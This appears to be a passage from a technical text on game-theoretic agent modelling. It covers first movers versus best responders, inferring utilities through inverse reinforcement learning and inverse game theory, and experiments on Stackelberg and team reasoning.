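Listing both the actor and the critic creates a different problem, because the critic may wrongly score the action not taken. The proof avoids this by using a critic that scores *both* actions correctly, but best response alone doesn't guarantee such a critic, since the critic's loss depends only on the score of the action taken. With the original probabilities, suppose the actor takes action 0, and the critic scores action 0 at 0.2 and action 1 at 0. The critic has made no error on the action taken, and the actor has chosen the action with the higher score, so neither can gain by changing alone. Under Definition 19, a first mover that lists two agents must treat this as a possible response, and will count on it if it suits its own goals, whereas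 a first mover that lists one reward maximiser will predict action 1.

For larger groups, one can test whether listing the group as a single agent predicts its behaviour well enough. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries would pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, predicted the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent, and compared these predictions with a forecast that pollution would stay at its original level. The single-agent model's error was 95.0% smaller than the forecast's when each country chose the level that maximised its citizens' total utility, and 88.6% smaller when each country followed its median vote. But when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9.3% *larger*. So whether it is useful to list a country as one agent depends on how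 the country makes decisions.

However, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group is at most a trivial agent if none of its mechanisms responds to anything and the simplified model preserves all distinctions among the group's direct causes.

The choice of variables can also cause the wrong things to be identified as agents. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits a decision but includes its direct effects, their procedure will label those effects as decisions. Given a model that contains a door but not the person who opens it, the procedure could therefore classify the door as an agent. It also treats agents that share a utility function as a single agent, such as a person and a robot built to help that person.

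### The cost of each mistake

In the running game with pure policies, S can make two mistakes about F's agency. It can list a device as an agent, or treat an agent as a device. The table gives S's choice and payoff.

| | S lists F | S does not list F |
|---|---|---|
| **F is an agent that adapts to S** | Down, 3 | Up, 2 |
| **F is a device stuck at Left** | Down, 1 | Up, 2 |

S loses 1 from each mistake. Only wrongly listing the device surprises S, who expected 3, and this difference affects whether experience can correct the mistake.

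Suppose S thinks that F is an agent with probability *r* and a device stuck at Left with probability 1 − *r*. Up gives S a payoff of 2 in either case. Down gives S 3*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 2*r* on average, so Down is better when *r* exceeds 1/2. In general, if S loses *a* by wrongly listing F as an agent and *b* by wrongly leaving it off, S should act as though F is an agent when *r* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

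The threshold is the same if the device is stuck at Right. Down then gives S 3 against either opponent, while Up gives 2 against an agent and 4 against the device, for an average of 4 − 2*r*. S doesn't need to know which action the device is stuck at, because Up is worth 1 more than Down against either fixed action and 1 less against an agent.

Mixed policies lower the threshold. If S plays Up with probability one half, S gets 3.5 from an agent that breaks the tie in S's favour and 1.5 from a device stuck at Left. S's expected payoff is 1.5 + 2*r*, which is higher than 2 when *r* exceeds 1/4. Mixing keeps most of the benefit S gets if F adapts, while losing less if F doesn't adapt.

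These thresholds apply to the probability that F is an agent *and* adapts to S's policy. An agent that cannot find out what S has committed to may expect Up and play Left, and S then loses as much as it would if F were a device. Since a belief model does not include *r*, S has to compare *r* with the threshold before drawing up the list.

### Unnoticed players and uncertain numbers

If S treats F as fixed, F is still in S's picture of the world, but a player may also fail to notice something altogether. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo developed a framework for this in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007). Players may be unaware of some moves, so they may have different games in mind. A *generalised Nash equilibrium* gives each player a strategy for every game the player might take to be the real one. Each strategy must be a best response if that game is the real one, and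 every game of this kind has such an equilibrium. S's failure to list F fits the framework if S has in mind a game where Left is F's only move. S then plays Up, and F, who knows the real game, answers Left. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) applies the framework to other solution concepts, mainly sequential equilibrium. The framework can also represent players who know they may be missing something. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) compares this to the way chess programs analyse a game. A belief model has no counterpart to such players, because S cannot list an agent it hasn't thought of.

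In other situations, players know that others may be involved but not how many. Myerson's *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* analyses games where the set of players is not common knowledge. Under two simplifying conditions, the numbers of players of each type are independent and follow Poisson distributions, so a type with an average of *m* players has exactly *k* with probability e^(−*m*)*m*^*k*/*k*!. A voter who expects two opponents on average should therefore allow a 14% chance that there are none, which matters if voting takes time or effort. Myerson and Wärneryd's *Population Uncertainty in Contests* (2006) shows that, when at least one participant is certain to take part, total spending in equilibrium is strictly lower if the number of contestants is uncertain than if it is known and equal to the same average. A contestant who assumed that exactly the average number were taking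 part would therefore expect too much spending.

### Human and machine opponents

People seem to change their assumptions when told they are facing a machine. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game for money in April 2024. Three players each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won £3. If everyone expects everyone else to reason this through, they all choose 0, but a player's best choice depends on what they believe about the others. Each student played once against two other students and once against the language models ChatGPT and Claude.

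The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four said they expected them to cooperate. These students believed that the models reasoned more strategically than other students or wanted to share the prize, rather than treating them as fixed devices.

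The order of play weakens this result, because all the games against students came first, and the students may have worked out the game as they played. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against students was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages falls to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.153). The rise in choices of 0, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is then only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

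Barak and Costa-Gomes asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 for their choices, and both answered 50. Any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50, so the students who wrongly expected the models to choose 0 still won.

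## Believing that an agent has a given utility function

Once S has listed F as an agent, it has to assign F a utility function. This amounts to a belief about how F would respond to every policy available to S, including those S will never adopt.

In the running game, suppose S believes that F wants S to do well, so S believes that F's utility function returns the value of S's payoff node instead of F's own. S then predicts that F will play Right whichever action S takes, because Right raises S's payoff by 2. S plays Up and expects a payoff of 4.

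### Utilities as functions and utilities as nodes

In a MAID, an agent maximises the sum of its own utility nodes. Jørgensen and colleagues keep utility functions outside the diagram because of cases like the two agents, one of whom wants more bicycles and the other fewer. Let *B* be the number of bicycles. If the agents' utilities were nodes, they would be N₁ = *B* and N₂ = −*B*. A causal model allows interventions on any node, so someone could set N₁ to 10 while *B* stays at 5 and N₂ at −5. But if the first agent's utility *is* the number of bicycles, rather than an effect of it, no event in the world corresponds to this intervention.

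The argument is weaker against interventions on the rule that produces N₁. Replacing N₁ = *B* with N₁ = −*B* would sensibly mean that the first agent has changed its mind and now also wants fewer bicycles. Jørgensen and colleagues use utility nodes themselves when convenient. Their pollution simulation has an explicit utility node because they intervene on the citizens' preferences. They also draw the utilities of the actor and the critic as nodes, to stay close to an earlier presentation, and note that functions would have worked too.

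Functions have a practical advantage for belief models because two observers can agree on every node and arrow in the diagram and still disagree about F's goal. If F's goal were by definition the node labelled as F's utility, S would take that node's payoff table from the context and could never be wrong about what F wants.

### Differences that do not affect best responses

Many inaccurate utility functions are harmless. Suppose F's true utility is U_F and S believes it to be

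U′(*s*, *f*) = *k* · U_F(*s*, *f*) + *g*(*s*),

where *s* and *f* are the two players' actions, *k* is a positive number and *g* is any function of S's action. When F compares Left with Right, *g*(*s*) appears on both sides and cancels. The believed advantage of Left is *k* times the true advantage, so it has the same sign. If S mixes, the expected value of *g* depends only on *p* and cancels in the same way. F therefore has the same best responses under both functions in every context, and S makes the same choice.

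For example, S might believe that F gets 1 from Up-Left, 0 from Up-Right, 5 from Down-Left and 6 from Down-Right. The F that S imagines would much prefer S to play Down, whereas the real F can get 1 whichever move S plays. Both versions of F answer Up with Left and Down with Right, so the mistake doesn't affect S's choice.

What S needs to know about F comes down to two numbers. Let *d*(Up) be F's gain from playing Left instead of Right when S plays Up, and *d*(Down) the same gain when S plays Down. Their true values are 1 and −1. F prefers Left when

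*p* · *d*(Up) + (1 − *p*) · *d*(Down) > 0.

Only the signs of the two numbers matter if S is limited to pure policies, but their ratio also matters if S can mix. If S believes *d*(Down) is −3, it thinks F will stay with Right until *p* exceeds 3/4, so it chooses *p* = 3/4. F actually switches to Left once *p* exceeds 1/2, so S ends up worse off than if it had played Up, even though it correctly ranked F's options against each of its own actions.

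The cancellation also assumes that S's action doesn't depend on F's. If S saw F's move before acting, *g*(*s*) could differ between Left and Right.

### When F is itself a first mover

A first mover expects others to adapt to its policy, so it cares about terms that a best responder ignores. This difference doesn't show up in the running game because Up is dominant for S. If F moves first and has an accurate belief model, it expects S to play Up whatever F does, so *g*(Up) is the same for both of F's options.

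The effect appears if S instead gets 1 from either Up-Left or Down-Right and 0 otherwise, while F's payoffs stay the same. If F is a first mover that lists S correctly, it expects S to play Up when it plays Left and Down when it plays Right. The table shows what F expects to get under three utility functions.

| F's utility function | Left, expecting Up | Right, expecting Down | F's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
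| F's payoff | 1 | 1 | Either |
| F's payoff, plus 1 if S plays Up | 2 | 1 | Left |
| F's payoff, plus 1 if S plays Down | 1 | 2 | Right |

All three functions give F the same best responses, so someone who has only seen F best-respond to S cannot tell which of them F has. They can predict how F will best-respond, but not what F will do when it moves first. Multiplying F's utility by a positive number doesn't change F's choices in either case, because it never changes which of two expected utilities is larger.

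### What choices reveal about goals

S may have only F's past behaviour to go on. Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's activity. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identifies a key issue as degeneracy, the existence of a large set of reward functions that make the observed policy optimal. The paper proposes picking a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Computers can solve this problem efficiently, but the choice is a heuristic, because an agent may well have followed its policy for a small advantage.

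In the running game, if S has always played Up and F has always answered Left, a best-responding F must have *d*(Up) ≥ 0. This record contains no information about *d*(Down), which S needs in order to tell whether committing to Down would benefit it. S can learn the sign of *d*(Down) by committing to Down and watching F answer Right. By committing to different mixtures, S can also find that F switches at *p* = 1/2, so *d*(Up) and *d*(Down) are equal and opposite. S then knows everything about U_F that affects a best responder's behaviour, and only *k* and *g* remain unknown.

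Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a related result in 2021 for agents with entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for choosing somewhat randomly. They resolve the ambiguity by using demonstrations of the same reward function in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates. S's commitments create such differences for F.

Randomness in F's choices can make its utility function easier to infer. Suppose F plays Left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its gain from doing so. If F answers Up with Left 73% of the time, *d*(Up) is about 1, and if it does so 88% of the time, *d*(Up) is about 2. A perfectly rational F would play Left every time in both cases, which would show only that *d*(Up) isn't negative. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) obtains a provably efficient learning method by dropping the assumption of perfect rationality.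 Earlier work had shown that similar inference problems are statistically or computationally intractable when players are perfectly rational.

The calculation works only if S knows how F's choices depend on its utility. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this assumed relationship a behavioural model. Most methods assume that people choose optimally apart from some noise, but people often care about risk and discount the future in ways that the standard models exclude. The paper cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced the errors. It also cites work by Freedman and colleagues showing that an observer who is wrong about an agent's options can be catastrophically wrong about its goals. For example, if a device is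 stuck at Left, an observer who thinks it could have played Right will conclude that it likes Left.

How much of this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that knowing an agent's true motives is necessary for understanding its preferences, but not for imitating it. S's needs lie in between, because it can be wrong about F's motives as long as it correctly predicts F's answers to policies that S hasn't yet tried.

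### Separating goals from irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an agent's behaviour rules out no reward function unless the observer makes assumptions about the agent's rationality and biases. The paper describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

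A natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. They argue that the following explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
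- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else.

They expect a sensible account of someone's goals and biases to be longer than any of these. Such an account also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way. In the running game, F would behave identically whether it was maximising its payoffs or minimising their negatives.

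The argument is not completely formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and reply that any reasonable language can express operations such as reversing a reward function in a few steps.

This result is a bigger problem for an assistant that acts on a person's behalf than for S. It assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so the observer has nothing left to predict and only has to work out what would be good for the person. An assistant that picked the mirror image would work against the person it was meant to help. S only wants to predict F, and the two accounts predict F equally well. Definition 19 also excludes the mirror image by assuming that every listed agent best-responds.

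S has the same problem when F's behaviour looks like a mistake. Suppose F answers Left to Down as well as to Up. S could conclude that F likes Left for its own sake, or that F wants the payoffs in the table but has misunderstood the game. The two explanations predict different behaviour if someone explains the rules to F. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about goals or rationality that it cannot get from observation alone. They note that people often agree on when someone is being irrational, so people must share some such assumptions.

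### Inferring several players' utilities at once

Inverse game theory starts from the observed behaviour of several players and looks for utilities that would make it an equilibrium. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) uses correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player its own action, and no player can gain by doing something else. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

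Let P(*a*, *b*) be the observed probability that a player takes action *a* while the others take actions *b*. The player's utility *u* fits the observations if, for every action *a* and every alternative *a*′,

Σ_b P(*a*, *b*) · [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0.

Any term that depends only on *b* cancels inside the brackets, so observed equilibria can't reveal it. A utility of 0 for everything always fits, as does any positive multiple of a utility that fits. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the zero solution by requiring the numbers that describe each player's utility to add up to 1. In some games a constant utility still meets this requirement. They suggest avoiding it by choosing non-negative numbers with the greatest entropy, but entropy is greatest when the numbers are all equal, which is the constant solution.

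If the observed outcome is always Up-Left, the inequalities require only that S likes Up-Left at least as much as Down-Left, and that F likes Up-Left at least as much as Up-Right.

Mixed equilibria give more precise information, but they may not show which of two opposite preferences an agent has. In the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, the second player goes to the opera with probability 1/3, and the first player must be indifferent between the opera and the football. Let *x* be the first player's gain from choosing the opera over the football when the second player is at the opera, and *y* the same gain when the second player is at the football. Indifference requires *x*/3 + 2*y*/3 = 0. The true values, *x* = 2 and *y* = −1, satisfy this equation, but so do *x* = −2 and *y* = 1, which describe someone who wants to avoid the other player. Assuming perfect rationality therefore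 isn't enough to rule out the opposite goals here.

An observer can narrow down the possible utilities by watching the same players in several games. Kuleshov and Schrijvers give the example of drivers who use the same road network every day, with different roads closed on different days. They show that a computer can find suitable utilities in polynomial time for most standard families of games with compact descriptions, if the observer knows the game's structure, such as which players affect one another. If the observer has to infer the structure too, the problem is NP-hard in general. Explaining an equilibrium is easier than finding one, since computing a Nash equilibrium is hard even with two players.

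Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inverse Game Theory*, write that existing methods either apply only to specific games or scale poorly with the number of players. They propose a method for general games with many players, which restates the task as an inverse variational inequality problem. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) assumes that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome and looks for weights that make the observed actions consistent with an equilibrium. This removes much of the ambiguity, but only if the list of features is right. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the whole set of feasible payoffs, which avoids choosing among them arbitrarily.

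An observer who assumes equilibrium can also misjudge what a first mover wants. When S is a first mover with an accurate belief model, the players end up at Down-Right. If the observer assumes this is a Nash equilibrium, they will wrongly infer that S does at least as well with Down as with Up when F plays Right. S plays Down because of what it believes about F, so the observer can't work out what S wants without also working out what S believes.

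### People's beliefs about what others want

Research on negotiation has found that people often offer more than the other side needs to accept. They may be generous, or they may wrongly believe that the other side would reject a smaller offer. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, tried to separate these two explanations in an experiment.

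The players in the experiment moved pieces across a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and needed a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. They earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 25 for each square they finished short of it, and earned 10 for each unused chip. Before moving, one player, the *proposer*, could offer to exchange chips with another, the *responder*. The responder could accept, reject, or take an offer from a third player, whose chips the proposer couldn't see. In one example, a swap raises the proposer's score from 15 to 130 and the responder's from −10 to 5. A proposer typically had between 40 and 400 possible offers.

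In the model, a player's utility from an exchange is a weighted sum of its own gain and the other player's gain. The proposer has one pair of weights for its own preferences and another for what it believes the responder wants. It uses the believed weights to estimate the chance that the responder will accept an offer, and multiplies this by its own utility from the offer. The higher the product, the more likely the proposer is to make that offer. The proposer is a kind of first mover, except that it expects a noisy response and may believe there are several types of responder.

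Sixty-nine people played 15 rounds each, in anonymous pairings that changed every round, and earned about $25 on average. Ficici and Pfeffer used 536 proposals to compare several versions of the model on data not used for fitting. The table gives the average negative log likelihood (lower is better) and converts it into the typical probability that the model assigned to the offer the person actually made.

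| Assumption about the proposer | Negative log likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5.011 | 0.67% |
| Believes the responder shares its own utility function | 4.499 | 1.11% |
| Has no beliefs about the responder | 4.422 | 1.20% |
| Has correct beliefs | 4.087 | 1.68% |
| Has possibly wrong beliefs, the same for all proposers | 4.080 | 1.69% |
| Has possibly wrong beliefs, which differ between types of proposer | 4.070 | 1.71% |

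A model in which proposers assume that responders share their utility function predicted offers less well than one in which proposers don't think about the responder at all. But the first model is stricter than the general idea that people assume others share their utility function. It allows each proposer to believe in only one type of responder, although two types fitted the responders' behaviour best. It also requires proposers to believe that responders' choices are exactly as noisy as their own, because the size of the weights also determines how noisy a player's choices are. A proposer who believed that responders want the same things but choose more carefully would therefore count against the model.

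The evidence that people's beliefs were wrong is much weaker. The most flexible version fit only slightly better than the one with correct beliefs (p = 0.07, one-sided), and it did worse on one other measure. Still, the fitted beliefs differed a good deal from the facts. About 67% of responders cared mostly about their own gain, while the rest cared more about keeping the proposer's gain down. In a representative run, about three quarters of proposers believed that the two types were almost equally common, and the others believed that 97% of responders were of the first type. The versions with correct and mistaken beliefs behaved almost identically on average, but in some games they ranked particular offers in opposite orders.

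Ficici and Pfeffer prove that, for a single type of proposer, no two settings of the weights produce the same behaviour over all possible offers, so preferences and beliefs are separable in principle. But the proof relies on offers with arbitrarily large gains, which the board game does not have. It also assumes that the behavioural model is correct. Ficici and Pfeffer point out that a proposer might make a generous offer because it dislikes risk. Their model could represent this only as a preference for generosity or a mistaken belief about the responder.

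## Two agents who each expect the other to respond

A first mover with an accurate belief model is still wrong about how another first mover chooses. This mistake can help both agents if they share a goal, but if their interests diverge, it can leave both worse off than if each had taken the other's policy as given.

### Two agents with a shared goal

In the favourable case, an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents have the same utility function and each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and 0 if their choices differ. Their policies are deterministic.

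If both agents best-respond, the model has two solutions. Both may choose 1, but both may also choose 0, because neither can then do better by changing only its own choice.

Now suppose both agents are first movers with accurate belief models. The first expects the second to answer 0 with 0, which is worth 1, and 1 with 1, which is worth 2, so it chooses 1. The second reasons the same way, so the only solution is for both to choose 1. Each wrongly believes that the other's policy depends on its own, but this does no harm because each still correctly predicts the other's choice.

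Game theorists call this the Hi-Lo game. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) describes a version from doubles tennis. The server aims wide or down the centre, and the server's partner prepares to intercept the return from one or the other. They are twice as likely to win the point if both choose wide as if both choose centre, and they have no chance if their choices differ. The paper cites experiments by Bardsley and colleagues in which more than 96% of players chose the better option.

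Standard game theory has trouble explaining why. A player has a reason to choose the better option only if it expects the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position. Treating the other's choice as a coin toss does not break this circle. It makes the better option worth 1 on average and the worse one 1/2, but if this argument were sound, the other player could use it too and would then choose the better option for certain, which contradicts the coin toss. A first mover avoids the circle by assuming that the other's choice will follow from its own.

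### Describing the pair as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues use the example to show that whether a group counts as one agent can depend on how its members reason. They count a group as one agent if treating it as one correctly predicts what it does. Many philosophers require more, such as shared intentions or members who think of one another as collaborators.

To apply the criterion here, one compares two models:

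1. The detailed model has two decision nodes, one for each agent. The simple model has one decision node, whose value is a pair of choices such as (1, 1).
2. A translation links the models. The two agents' choices become the pair, and the payoff table stays the same.
3. One intervenes on the detailed model, for example by installing a new payoff table, and finds its solutions.
4. One makes the translated intervention on the simple model and finds its solutions.
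5. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the outcomes match for every intervention that the translation covers.

With the payoffs above, a single best-responding agent that controls the pair chooses (1, 1). Two separate best responders could end up at either (1, 1) or (0, 0), so the simple model has one solution where the detailed model has two, and the test fails. Two first movers choose (1, 1), as the single agent does. If the payoff for (0, 0) rises from 1 to 3, the single agent and the first movers switch to (0, 0), but the best responders may stay at (1, 1).

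Because the translation joins the two decisions, the test never fixes one agent's policy while leaving the other free. Suppose someone forced the first agent to choose 0 in the original example. The second agent, as a first mover, would still choose 1, and both would get 0. A best responder would switch to 0, and both would get 1. So the two first movers behave like one agent when the payoffs change, but not when someone interferes with only one of them.

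### When two outcomes are equally good

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the single-agent description is valid for first movers, but this requires an assumption about ties. Suppose (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both worth 2. Each agent can rationally choose 0 or 1, and nothing in the definition makes their choices match. If the first picks 0 and the second picks 1, each expects 2 and gets 0. A single agent would never choose that pair. Best responders with deterministic policies have no solution in which their choices differ, so first movers may do worse than best responders in this example.

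The agents therefore have to break ties the same way, which requires a shared ranking of *pairs*. Each agent finds the highest-ranked pair among the best ones and plays its part in it. A rule such as "choose 0 when in doubt" isn't enough. It works for the tie between (0, 0) and (1, 1), but if (0, 1) and (1, 0) are worth 2 and the other pairs nothing, both agents choose 0 and get nothing.

Two copies of the same program could have such a ranking built in, provided each copy knew which role it had, but two strangers would have to rely on a convention. Jørgensen and colleagues note that notions of rationality other than best response may be particularly relevant for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters.

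### Two first movers in the running game

S and F do not share a goal. If F is a first mover with an accurate belief model, it expects S to play Up whatever F does, because Up is dominant for S. Against Up, F gets 1 from Left and 0 from Right, so it plays Left. But S plays Down, because it expects F to answer with Right. They end up at Down-Left, where S gets 1 and F gets 0.

S expected 3 and F expected 1. Each had correctly listed the other as an agent and given it the right utility function. If S had left F off its list, S would have played Up and got 2, and F would have got 1. Both would have done better, even though S would have falsely believed that F was not an agent.

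The table shows all four cases for pure policies, with S's payoff first.

| | F best-responds | F is a first mover |
|---|---|---|
| **S best-responds** | Up-Left: 2, 1 | Up-Left: 2, 1 |
| **S is a first mover** | Down-Right: 3, 1 | Down-Left: 1, 0 |

As a first mover, F plays Left whatever S does, so for S's purposes it is as unresponsive as the device stuck at Left.

Allowing mixed policies makes the outcome less bad. S then plays Up with probability one half and F still plays Left, so S gets 1.5 and F gets 0.5. Both would still do better if S always played Up.

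F never gains from being a first mover in this game. If S best-responds, F gets 1 whether or not it is a first mover, but if S is a first mover, F gets 0 by being one too, instead of 1. Both do best when S leads and F follows, but a belief model has no entry for who leads.

### The Stackelberg heuristic

Colman and Bacharach (1997) proposed that people often reason this way. In their *Stackelberg heuristic*, each player assumes that the other will anticipate its strategic thinking, so it looks for the action that is best for it if the other replies optimally, as a first mover would.

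Colman and Bacharach also require the two players' choices to form a Nash equilibrium. They call a game that meets this condition *Stackelberg-soluble*. The Hi-Lo game meets it, but the running game does not, because S would rather play Up against Left, and F would rather play Right against Down.

When best responses are unique, the condition means that both players' predictions come true. Each predicts that the other will best-respond to its choice, so both are right exactly when each choice is a best response to the other. But to check the condition, S has to work out what F would choose as a first mover, and a belief model alone isn't enough for that.

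Colman and Bacharach prove that every game of common interest, in which one outcome is strictly better for every player than all the others, is Stackelberg-soluble. They also prove that if a soluble game has several Nash equilibria, its solution is the one that is best for both players. When best responses are unique, this is because each player, choosing as a leader, considers every outcome in which the other player best-responds. These outcomes include all the equilibria, so each player chooses something at least as good for itself as any equilibrium.

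A solvable game can still turn out badly for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each therefore expects the other to defect, and both do. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

It is less clear why a player should expect a response from someone who can't see its choice. Colman and Bacharach suggest an *evidentialist* justification, in which a player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. The 2014 paper discusses a detailed version called social projection theory. Suppose a player in the Hi-Lo game starts out considering every proportion of people choosing the better option equally likely. After observing only its own choice, it should put the probability that the other player will choose the same at 2/3. The better option is then worth 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 and the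 other 2/3 × 1 = 2/3.

Colman and colleagues object that nobody starts from such complete ignorance, and that one more observation means little to someone with ordinary experience of other people. They also doubt that merely contemplating an option gives a player evidence of anything. The theory does not cover cases where the players have different options or where the same action has different consequences for each of them.

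They themselves make the weaker claim that players choose *as if* they believed others could anticipate them. This may describe behaviour well, but it doesn't explain why the behaviour is reasonable, and the players in the running game would have needed to know when it isn't.

Their version of the heuristic, *strong Stackelberg reasoning*, also deals with ties. It assumes that a player is never indifferent between two outcomes if the other player prefers one of them, because people always care at least a little about how others fare. ("Strong" here refers to unique best responses, not to the optimistic tie-breaking of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.) This assumption removes the tie, but the leader still doesn't know which outcome the follower will choose, since a friendly follower would choose the one the leader prefers and a spiteful follower would choose the other.

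### What people choose in experiments

In *Stackelberg reasoning in mixed-motive games*, Colman and Stirk (1998) had 100 people play 12 two-by-two games, one for each possible ordering of the payoffs in a symmetric game without ties. In the nine games that were Stackelberg-soluble, players significantly preferred the actions that the Stackelberg heuristic recommends.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Going through the possible orderings shows that six of the nine soluble games have a dominant action, which the heuristic also recommends, so a player doesn't need to think about the other player at all. In the remaining three, the heuristic leads to the outcome that is best for both, which a player could also reach by looking for the highest total payoff. Colman and Stirk found that players gave dominance and maximising the joint payoff as reasons significantly more often in the soluble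 games than in the others.

One of those three games is the stag hunt, named after an example from Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, but either can chase a hare alone. In the version Colman and colleagues discuss, each hunter gets 9 if both go for the stag and 7 if both go for hares. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A first mover compares 9 with 7 and goes for the stag. A hunter who expects the other to choose at random goes for a hare, which is worth 7.5 on average, against 4.5 for the stag.

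In Colman and Stirk's stag hunt, 79% of players chose to cooperate, so most of them were not assuming a random partner. But with the payoffs above, hunting stag is the better choice only if the other hunter does the same with probability above 7/8. At the observed rate of 79%, hunting stag earns 7.11 on average and hunting hare earns 7.79.

Colman and colleagues designed larger games in which the theories make different predictions. In their first experiment, 68 students and employees at the University of Leicester played eight games with three actions per player and four games with four actions per player. One randomly chosen game determined their pay, and they received no feedback between games. The paper compared strong Stackelberg reasoning with three alternatives. A *team reasoner* aims for the outcome with the highest total payoff. A *Level-1* player assumes the other player chooses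 at random. A *Level-2* player assumes the other is a Level-1 player.

In one of the three-action games, a player gets 3 from action A and 2 from B or C if the other player makes the best reply, so a player using strong Stackelberg reasoning chooses A. Against a random opponent, B has the highest average payoff. The players get the highest total payoff, 7, only if both choose C. In this game 25 people chose A, 28 chose B and 15 chose C, which is not significantly different from random choice (p = 0.129). Choices did differ significantly from random in the other 11 games.

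The table shows the average share of choices that matched each kind of reasoning.

| Kind of reasoning | Three-action games | Four-action games |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 37% | 46% |
| Strong Stackelberg | 31% | 18% |
| Team reasoning | 20% | 27% |
| Level-2 | 11% | 9% |

The figures for three-action games are estimates, because two of the four theories predict the same action in each game. Colman and colleagues divided the choices of that action between the two theories according to how often people followed each one in games where no other theory predicted the same action. Before this adjustment, people chose the Stackelberg action 38% of the time, slightly more than the 33% expected from random choice. In the four-action games, each action matches exactly one theory, so random choice would give each theory 25%. People's choices matched Stackelberg reasoning less often than that, and team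 reasoning only slightly more often.

A second experiment with 59 people gave similar results. Across the two experiments, people made the Stackelberg choice 31–36% of the time in three-action games and 17–19% of the time in four-action games.

Most players reported using more than one kind of reason in the same game, 79% in the first experiment and 88% in the second. In the second experiment, 28% of the players who began with a Stackelberg reason switched to Level-1 reasoning or to avoiding the worst payoff. Colman and colleagues think the larger games may have been too demanding. A player who reasons as a leader has to find and remember the other player's best reply to each action, while a team reasoner only has to look for the cell with the highest total payoff.

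Pulford, Colman and Lawrence (2014), in *Strong Stackelberg Reasoning in Symmetric Games*, also found signs of Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric three-action games, but players tended to abandon it when it led to small payoffs.

All 12 games in *Explaining Strategic Coordination* were Stackelberg-soluble, so the experiments show that some people choose like first movers when both players can do so successfully. They didn't test whether people would stop choosing this way in a game like that of S and F, where two first movers mislead each other.

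### Team reasoning

Team reasoning offers a different account of why people coordinate. A team reasoner asks what *we* want and what its own part in that is, rather than what it wants as an individual and how to get it. In the Hi-Lo game, each player's part is obviously to choose the better option, because the total payoff is highest when both do.

The single-node model of the two agents with a shared goal describes such a team. Two separate first movers make the same choices as the team if they break ties alike, so the behavioural test for a collective agent can't show whether its members think as a team.

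In theories of team reasoning, players generally reason as a team only if they expect others to do so too. In a version by Bacharach, everyone knows the probability that a player will reason as a team member, and players do so only if that probability is high enough to make it worthwhile for the group.

A player's utility function should already include any concern the player has for others, which is a theoretical difficulty for team reasoning. Team reasoning changes how players reason, and no change to the utility functions in a belief model can reproduce this. For example, giving each player in the Hi-Lo game the sum of both payoffs turns the payoffs of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, but each player still has no reason to choose the better option unless it expects the other to. Colman and colleagues consider this departure from individual choice the theory's main problem, although they accept that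 the theory explains behaviour in experiments with money.

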